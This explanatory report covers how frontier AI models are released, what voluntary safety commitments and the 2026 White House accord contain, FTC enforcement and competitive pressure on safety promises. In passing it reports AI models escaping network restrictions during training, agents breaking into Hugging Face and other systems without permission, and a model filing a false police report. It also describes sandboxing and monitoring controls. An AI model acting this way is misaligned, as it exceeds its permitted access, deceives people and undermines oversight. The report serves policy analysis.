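# Voluntary safety commitments, government regulation, and the authority of safety officers at frontier AI developers

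## How a frontier model is released and who can stop it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. In the United States, an employee of the company judges whether a new model is safe enough to release to the public. Federal regulators crash-test vehicles, publish the results and set national car safety standards, but AI companies, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), mostly police themselves.

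The judgement matters because a release is hard to take back. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), an early paper on the problem, gives the reasons: dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once people have access to it and to stop its capabilities from spreading.

Can voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep, substitute for binding rules? And can safety staff who may only advise hold back a release that their executives want? The answers depend on each other because, where no law can stop a release, only people inside the company can. A promise to withhold an unsafe model is then only about as effective as the authority of the people who must invoke it.

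### From the training run to the public

*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's statement of 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and sets out protections for each. During research, OpenAI contains the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, and monitors its behaviour closely. For external deployment, it adds safeguards against misuse and misalignment at scale.

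A model on that route starts with a training run. It first learns to predict text, then earns rewards for completing tasks, a phase called reinforcement learning. The run produces saved copies of the model (checkpoints), records of suspicious behaviour, and scores such as perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text, but by itself it indicates little about safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

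In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to documentation that amounts to a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. Several senior managers, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the documentation, and each should be able to veto the run, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). OpenAI said it had begun to implement these proposals and expected to adjust them.

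A developer can also stop a model during training. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration flaw in DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

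Staff meanwhile test what the model can do, following the company's safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it will respond when it finds them. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its protections. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if, among other possibilities, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

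The tests produce results and a judgement about whether the model has crossed a threshold. Weak testing can miss that a model has crossed it, and METR found that only seven of the twelve policies state an intention to draw out a model's full capability. Testers supply evidence but do not, in that role, decide what happens next.

External evaluators, people or organizations outside the company that test its models or check its safety claims, can also supply evidence. *Featured Research*, METR's list of its evaluations, labels some entries "Partnership" (GPT-5, Claude Opus 5.5) and others "No company involvement" (DeepSeek-R1). Without the developer's cooperation, an evaluator can generally test only what the public can already access, which is too late to inform the decision to release.

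OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors cover access and publication, but leave the decision to release a model with OpenAI. In November 2026 the company agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to materials such as checkpoints, source code and training data, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. A critic told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but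 not simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to the terms that the blogger TheZvi collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which the company's own staff and systems use the model, often before any public release. IT之家 reported that OpenAI employees can give a model at this stage access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, which increases the risk. Ordinary work reveals behavior that tests may miss, such as whether the model tries to get around restrictions or sends sensitive data to places it should not. The company can keep a model out of internal deployment or withdraw it. Apollo will examine the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, but it can only report its findings.

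The evidence then goes to a safety review. Under OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive and other company leaders approve or reject the recommendation. The board oversees these decisions through a committee and can intervene. Some models are stopped at this stage. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026, and The News International, in *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, attributed the cancellation of the company's latest model to safety problems found in testing.

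The last stage is public release. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs officials to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for 30 days before deployment (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). Participation is voluntary, and the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The order also expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or permitting requirements for development or distribution, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*. Bills in Congress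 would require evaluation before deployment and provide for shutting down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November 2026, according to *United States*, Tam's survey of the emerging rules.

Government testers can still warn a developer if they find something alarming. But the Associated Press found that the federal testing centre has about $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

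### Four grades of authority

Companies describe many people as having "oversight" of a release, but these people's powers differ considerably, and their job titles are a poor guide to what they can do.

Advisory authority is the right to be heard before someone else makes a decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has this kind of authority, since it makes recommendations that the leadership may reject.

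A right to delay lets its holder postpone a release for a fixed time or until some condition is met, after which others decide. For example, a safety officer (the senior employee, whatever their title, responsible for judging whether a model meets the company's safety requirements) might be allowed to hold a launch for two weeks while biologists finish their tests. After that, the chief executive could launch anyway. The federal 30-day window gives the government no right to delay a release, because companies take part voluntarily.

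A veto is the power to stop a release, but not to order one. Similarly, under OpenAI's proposed review of training runs, which happens one stage earlier, any one manager can stop a run but none can approve it alone. If the chief executive can override a "veto" on appeal, its holder can only delay the decision.

Final decision authority is the power to decide whether a release goes ahead, with no executive able to reverse the decision. If a company gave this authority to its safety officer, the chief executive could not launch a model the officer had refused or withhold one the officer had cleared. This is more power than a veto, and proposals to "give safety the last word" do not always specify which of the two the officer would have.

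Each of these powers also has a limited scope. A veto over release does not cover training or internal deployment unless its terms include them. Its holder could refuse a public launch while the same model kept working inside the company with access to the company's code. A release veto would not have helped on 20 September either, because the model that reached the internet was still in training.

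Safety frameworks differ on whether they set conditions for halting deployment or development. Among the policies that METR compared in December 2025, those of Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions for halting deployment but not development. Magic's and NVIDIA's had conditions for halting development but not deployment, and Cohere's had neither. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches its "High" threshold. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

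### From voluntary to binding

A country can combine voluntary and mandatory safety rules, though people often discuss them as if it had to pick one. Existing arrangements range from one to the other, and several kinds can apply to the same company at once.

Voluntary commitments include the *Preparedness Framework* and the accord on safety controls that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. A company chooses what to promise and can revise the promise without a regulator's consent.

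Enforced self-regulation lies further along. Under this legal arrangement, a company writes its own safety rules and the state penalises it for breaking them. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but leaves much of the content to the developer. OpenAI responded to such laws with a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers Californian and European obligations, and kept its older *Preparedness Framework* alongside it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds, the amounts of computation above which a law applies to a model. A promise that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework* therefore seems to remain voluntary.

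Under direct regulation, the state writes the requirements itself and checks whether companies meet them, as it does for car safety. The strongest version includes blocking power, which is a public authority's legal power to prevent, delay or reverse the deployment of a model. Much direct regulation is binding but doesn't include this power. For example, a law can require companies to report a serious incident within a set number of hours without letting anyone halt a release.

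Executive Order 14409 is voluntary on its face, but Conner (2026) treats the testing framework that grew out of it as licensing in practice, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Outsiders have had trouble judging that claim because officials finalised the framework in August 2026 but did not release it. It was still unreleased when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September, and when Conner wrote in October.

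### Milestones, 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration; OpenAI (2023) reports on its progress that October.
- September 2023: A developer pilots the first safety framework, by METR's account.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes its *Preparedness Framework*, as it recalls in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025).
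- May 2024: Sixteen companies agree at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks.
- January 2026: California's frontier AI law takes effect.
- May 2026: OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework*.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, the subject of the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- July 2026: OpenAI's AI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
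- August 2026: The administration completes its testing framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.
- 12 September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) discuss in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.
- 20 September 2026: An OpenAI model in training gets past its network restrictions.
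- 28 September 2026: OpenAI publishes its guidelines on safety cases for training.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House accord, which Crowell & Moring summarise in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).
- 3 October 2026: David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, explains his departure in *The Atlantic*.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces a federal Super Intelligence Force.
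- 9 October 2026: The new task force tells developers that they must report security incidents.
- 11 October 2026: The *Telegraph* reports that Washington has dropped its request that developers not share unreleased models with Britain, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) record in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
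- November 2026: New York opens its registration portal for large frontier developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.
- November 2026: California sues OpenAI, alleging "loss of control" incidents.
- 16 November 2026: OpenAI signs agreements with four external evaluators.
- 18 November 2026: A report for California's governor seeks emergency shutdown powers, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.
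- 19 November 2026: Members of Congress outline a revised FRONTIER Act and a new SAFE AI Act.
- 1 December 2026: InfoCom reports OpenAI's proposal for shared capability limits, with proof of safeguards before a model exceeds one.

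## What voluntary commitments contain and how they can be enforced

Frontier developers have made three sets of joint promises about safety. In July 2023, a group of them promised the Biden White House that they would take steps such as testing models before release. In Seoul in May 2024, a larger group promised to define in advance when a model would be too dangerous to release. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, six companies promised to set up internal teams, outside audits and board committees. Outsiders can fairly easily tell when a company breaks some of these promises, but for most of the promises they have to take the company's word.

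### The three texts

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the July 2023 commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September and Apple a year later, which brought the total to sixteen.

The text contains eight commitments. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks with one another and with governments, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, to publish reports on what significant new models can and cannot do, to research the risks to society, and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer. Commitments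 about particular models covered only those more powerful than any on the market in mid-2023. The companies set no deadlines, but intended to keep the promises until regulation covered the same issues.

Outsiders can check whether a company has published a report on a new model, but not whether it has protected its weights well. Security is also harder to judge because the companies promised to "invest in" it without specifying what level would be enough. *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, a news report from September 2023, noted that companies would face no punishment if they failed to follow through.

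The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments each promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. They included most of the large American developers, as well as Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds, and describe what it would do if a model exceeded them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring its risks below the thresholds.

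That last promise is the most demanding in any of the three texts. But each company sets its own threshold, runs its own tests and judges its own safeguards, so it can comply by concluding that its model is below the threshold. The text also lets companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Outsiders can see whether a framework exists. For example, xAI published a draft in February 2025 that covered only future models, and observers could see that it missed its own May deadline for the final version, which it published in August.

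The 2026 accord has the fewest signatories. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting without signing. Both companies had signed the 2023 and 2024 commitments. The accord runs to one page plus a page of signatures, and its dates came only nine weeks later.

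| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7, later 16 | 16 at the summit, more later | 6 |
| Main duties | Test models, secure weights, share information, publish reports | Publish a framework with risk thresholds; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy | Set up internal controls, a checking team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee |
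| Deadline | None | February 2025, for the framework | None in the text; in December the companies accepted dates of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| What an outsider can check | Whether model reports and flaw-reporting schemes exist | Whether the framework exists and what it contains | Whether a company has named an auditor and a committee, if it announces them |
| What an outsider cannot check | Security of weights, quality of private testing | Whether a model has crossed a threshold | Whether the controls work, what the auditor found, whether anyone fixed it |

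### The accord's four layers

The accord begins with internal controls, under which companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. This is the only part of the accord in which the companies promised a result as well as a procedure, and the owner of a hacked system might notice a breach without the developer's help. Three of the six companies had already had such incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. A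 similar break-in now would appear to violate the accord, though the company could respond that it had controls and that they failed.

An internal team then checks whether the controls and monitoring work, and whether someone fixes the problems it finds. The accord gives this team no say over a launch, so the team has advisory authority at most.

The external layer is an independent "auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate properly. This is a narrower job than deciding whether a model is safe. An auditor could find that a company's monitoring and detection work as designed and still have no view on whether the company should release a model they flagged.

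The accord also leaves the choice of auditor to the company. Business Standard notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A developer can therefore agree the audit's scope with its chosen firm and replace that firm later. None of the accord's four layers requires the auditor's findings to be published. New California laws begin to address part of this problem by creating a process for validating AI auditors. Crowell & Moring compares this process with the accord's audit layer.

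The last layer is an independent committee of the board of directors. It oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company remedies the problems they find. Of the four layers, this one comes closest to a power to stop a release. A board can normally instruct a company's executives, so a committee with enough delegated authority could hold a model back until engineers had fixed it. But the accord does not require boards to delegate that authority or companies to fix problems before launch. A company could release a model in March, remedy the problem in June and claim to have complied. This layer may change little at OpenAI, which already had a board safety committee.

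So none of the layers comes with a veto, and whether one of them can stop a release depends on rules each company writes for itself.

On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, to agree on dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance by the same date. Since each company is to hire its auditor, it will almost certainly choose the auditor too. "Will aim to" is the weakest commitment in the statement, and it applies to the board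 committee, the only body listed that might be able to overrule a chief executive.

The signatories have moved at different speeds. OpenAI went furthest on external evaluation before the December meeting, reaching agreements with four outside assessors in November. Anthropic's most visible step has been to ask for more than the accord contains. On 30 November, its leaders and OpenAI's separately called for tighter rules (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have accepted the dates, which is their main public step under the accord itself.

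### How companies scored on the earlier promises

It is too early to score anyone on the accord. Researchers have scored the older pledges, and the results are mixed.

The fullest test of the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues. They scored all sixteen signatories against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

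Wang and colleagues measured disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but didn't say so would score zero, the same as one that left them exposed. Companies also have some reason not to describe their defences where thieves can read about them. The study therefore shows that the public had no way to tell whether the eleven companies had kept their promise two years after making it, but it can't show that they neglected security. High scores have a similar limitation, because a company can describe a practice well without following it. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

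The simplest test of compliance with the Seoul commitments is whether the frameworks exist. In December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, including those of Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original sixteen signatories. At least six of the sixteen were therefore missing from METR's list ten months after the deadline.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' documents on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent, with Anthropic highest. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Nearly all the frameworks lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk and did not specify the level of capability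 at which the company would pause development. The Seoul promise not to develop a model past some point has little force if the company never identifies that point.

The companies never agreed to this demanding standard. They promised to publish thresholds, not to manage risk as a nuclear operator does. The study also grades documents, so it can't establish whether a company followed its framework when a launch was at stake. Both sets of scores describe 2025, before the break-ins of 2026 and later rewrites of the frameworks, including a major revision of Anthropic's.

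### Reputation, staff, customers and investors

A promise with no law behind it can still have force if breaking it would harm the company, most obviously by damaging its reputation. For that to work, someone has to notice the breach and publicise it, and enough people have to care that the company would rather comply than face the criticism.

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. Google said it was honouring its public commitments. The dispute largely ended there because nobody had the authority to decide who was right. The criticism came five months after the release, though it may have made later delays more embarrassing.

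Public concern about AI is high enough to worry companies. An Associated Press-NORC poll found that 64 per cent of American adults think AI is developing too fast, and eight in ten consider it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. But people who distrust the whole industry have no particular reason to leave one developer for another. The public also depends on companies for much of the evidence about safety incidents. Anthropic disclosed only in October that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide in July, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were slow to give notice of some incidents, according to press accounts collected in Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

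Employees can fill that gap, since they see test results and internal arguments that outsiders don't. An engineer who thinks the company is about to break a promise can raise it with a manager, then with the board, and finally with a regulator or a journalist. Each step is riskier for the engineer than the one before, and the engineer may end up losing a job, shares and professional standing.

The law offers limited help to employees who report broken voluntary commitments, because whistleblower statutes mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and breaking a voluntary promise is usually legal. Current and former staff of frontier developers made this complaint in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. California's frontier AI law now protects some reports about catastrophic risk, but an employee in another state who reveals that the board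 committee never met may have no such protection.

Customers have leverage through their contracts. A bank or hospital that buys access to a model can require testing and incident notices, and can sue or leave if the developer fails to provide them. But customers bargain for their own protection, and a model that works well for a bank may still help someone else build a weapon.

Investors gain a stronger claim when a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed to do so on 26 October 2026. American securities law lets buyers sue over a materially false statement in the registration document, and its protection for many corporate forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. If Anthropic described a safety practice in that document that it did not follow, and the share price fell when the truth came out, shareholders could have a case.

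Shareholders would need the share price to fall, though. A company that profits from breaking a safety promise has not harmed its shareholders in any way they can sue over. Companies can also protect themselves by warning investors in advance. Anthropic cautioned in its filing that a federal investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

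### Action by the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is responsible for that investigation. Its oversight is the closest thing to official enforcement of a voluntary promise. No law requires a company to promise an outside audit, but a company that advertises one and doesn't carry it out may have deceived its customers.

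A case usually starts with a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena that compels a company to hand over documents or testimony. The company can petition to narrow or cancel the demand, as National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders* (2026) explains. If FTC staff find enough evidence, the commissioners vote on whether to bring a complaint, and the company either settles or contests it. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a claim was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. An order then forbids the conduct, and breaking the order brings fines.

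An order can require a company to delete a model. In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app company it had accused of misleading users about face recognition. The settlement required the company to delete models it had built from users' pictures.

The method works best on concrete claims made to customers. In a current case, the FTC alleges that the telehealth company Hims and Hers shared patients' health information with Meta and Snap after assuring patients that it protected their privacy, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026). The company gave this assurance directly to the people it allegedly misled, and investigators can trace a transfer of data.

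Most of the safety pledges would probably be harder for the FTC to enforce as deceptive claims. The companies made them to governments, and a court might doubt that paying chatbot users relied on them. Wording such as "will aim to" is also hard to prove false. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, and it generally acts after the harm, so it would rarely stop a dangerous release in time.

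Deception law also gives companies an incentive to make their next promises vaguer, which is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues recommended. A company that promises a named auditor, a date and a published report takes on more legal risk than one that promises to take safety seriously.

The FTC can avoid this problem by alleging unfairness, which does not require a promise. It must show that a practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and that the injury was not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The agency has used its powers against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity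 tests should be liable if the agents hack someone. A case based on that view would hold a developer to a general standard of care, regardless of what it had pledged.

The FTC opened its current inquiry in the summer of 2026, and it became public on 30 September, one day after the companies signed the accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). An official told Reuters that the inquiry is industry-wide and includes Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents. METR's inclusion could strengthen or weaken the accord's third layer, because an evaluator that expects investigators to read its files may work more carefully or may put less in writing.

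On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. It wanted marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The request for marketing materials suggests that investigators want to compare what the companies claimed with what their models did. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that unnamed people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Infobae reported that by 4 November the FTC had not brought a case against either company or given a date for the testimony.

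The agency's independence is also in doubt. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025, and when it voted on its pricing inquiry in October, only two of its five seats were filled, both by Republicans. Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*, a translated Reuters report, links the dismissals to greater White House control over regulators. Ferguson also co-chairs the task force working with the signatories on the accord. This gives him unusual leverage over them, but it also gives him a stake in the accord's success while he helps decide whether to pursue the companies that signed it. Anthropic told investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi reads the demand for its executives' testimony as apparent confirmation, though the FTC's statement about other companies somewhat weakens that reading.

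State attorneys general can act without the FTC. On the day of the document demands, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT. Their complaint concerns what OpenAI told users about a product already on sale, so it is an easier deception case than one over a pledge about unreleased models would be.

### The case for voluntary promises

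Defenders of voluntary commitments can reasonably argue that companies can adopt them faster than governments can pass laws. Six companies signed the accord within three months of the Hugging Face break-in, while Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by late November. A short accord is also easier to revise than a statute if it turns out to address the wrong danger.

Although the companies signed quickly, their minimum standards for internal controls are not due until four months after the ceremony. California's frontier AI law had by then been in force since January, so legislation was not always the slower route.

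Defenders also point out that developers know their models better than any official does, and that the federal testing centre is too small to close the gap. A legislature that tried to specify tests for dangerous capabilities would probably choose some that were obsolete by the time the law took effect. This is a good reason to let companies design the tests, but a much weaker reason to let them decide alone whether they have passed. The poor scores on weight security show how little the public learns when companies judge themselves. Under enforced self-regulation, companies would still contribute their expertise but could be penalised for violations.

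The best argument for voluntary promises is that they can become law. Companies agreed in Seoul to write safety frameworks, and California later made this a legal duty. The accord's signatories accept that it may make sense to codify their measures over time, and the FRONTIER Act before Congress shares many of its principles, including outside evaluation and stronger corporate governance, according to Crowell & Moring. Legislators can more easily require something that large companies already do, and those companies have more trouble claiming that the requirement is impossible.

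Voluntary commitments don't always come before regulation or lead to lasting rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 turned part of the 2023 testing pledge into a duty to report safety test results to the government, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Illinois lawmakers had acted on audits without waiting for the industry to go first. Politicians can also cite a pledge as a reason not to legislate. Trump, who has resisted new AI safety rules, called the accord "morally binding" and argued that AI companies should police themselves.

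Defenders of voluntary commitments find their most recent evidence in the companies' own conduct. No federal law required OpenAI to halt training in September or to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Those decisions show that a developer can give up time and revenue for safety when its leaders choose to, but they are weaker evidence of what happens when the leaders choose otherwise. On 30 November the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic cited their own voluntary pauses while asking for stricter rules.

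## How competition and revision change company promises

When one developer holds back a model for more safety work, its rivals use the time to catch up. Each company therefore has a reason to release early, even if all of them would rather wait. Each also has a reason to soften its promises as competition increases, and it can rewrite any promise it made voluntarily.

### A two-company game

In a hypothetical example of this incentive, companies A and B each have a new model that needs more safety work. Neither knows what the other will do when it decides whether to delay or release early. The table gives both companies' payoffs for each outcome, with A's first.

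| | B delays | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases early | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B delays, A gets a payoff of 3 by delaying and 4 by releasing early, since it has the market to itself for a while. If B releases early, A gets 1 by delaying and 2 by releasing early. A therefore gains 1 by releasing early, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both release early and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

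A promise to delay can change the result only if breaking it carries a penalty. The effect depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a company that releases early has a one-in-four chance of paying a fine of 6. The expected penalty is 1.5, so releasing early is worth 2.5 if the rival delays and 0.5 if the rival releases. Delaying is still worth 3 and 1 in those cases, so both companies delay. Any expected penalty above 1 has this effect, so if the chance of paying is one in ten, the fine has to exceed 10.

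The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If only A faces it, A delays and B releases early, so A gets 1 and B gets 4. American developers worry about the same outcome under rules that do not bind their Chinese rivals.

The game covers a single model, but real developers compete over one model after another. If A and B play it again with each new model, and each stops delaying for good once the other has released early, a company that releases early gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. It does better to keep delaying if it values each round more than half as much as the one before. But the threat of losing later rounds only deters early release if each company can see what the other did, and a training run is much easier to hide than a public release. The threat also fails if a single early release could win the whole race, because there would be no later rounds.

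Reputation can change the payoffs too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which good safety practices spread because they attract staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. If reputation reduced the reward for releasing alone from 4 to below 3, a company would prefer to delay whenever it expected its rival to delay. But Amodei is reporting his own experience as a chief executive, and he accepts that commercial competition also pushes standards down.

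The game also treats the companies as equals, but a developer that is six months ahead of its rival can delay for six weeks and still release first. Liability for harm works like the fine, but lawsuits take years and claimants have to trace the harm to a particular model. The payoffs also leave out the public, who may be worse off than either company if one of them releases an unsafe model.

Competitive pressure was visible before the incidents of 2026. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In February 2024 a senior safety researcher at a leading developer had told the same outlet that voluntary governance works until companies get close to human-level AI and competition takes over.

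### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test of that prediction, because it was the first safety framework of its kind and the company has revised it repeatedly. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections at each higher level. Anthropic defined ASL-2, which covered its models at the time, and ASL-3, the next level of risk. It also promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". This promise was meant to stop the company from reaching a dangerous level of capability before it had worked out what the next one would require.

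Anthropic changed how the levels worked in October 2024. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model would help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete pointed out that the policy then in force did not define ASL-4, which the company had promised to do. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and the company later added that the current version set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But in 2023 Anthropic had also promised "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was approaching the threshold, and the 2025 policy did not include them.

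The company's defence was that it had a proper process for making changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold itself to account. This process slows changes and involves more people, but all of them belong to structures that Anthropic created. Outsiders could also easily have missed this change, because the main version history did not flag it and readers had to open a marked-up PDF to find it.

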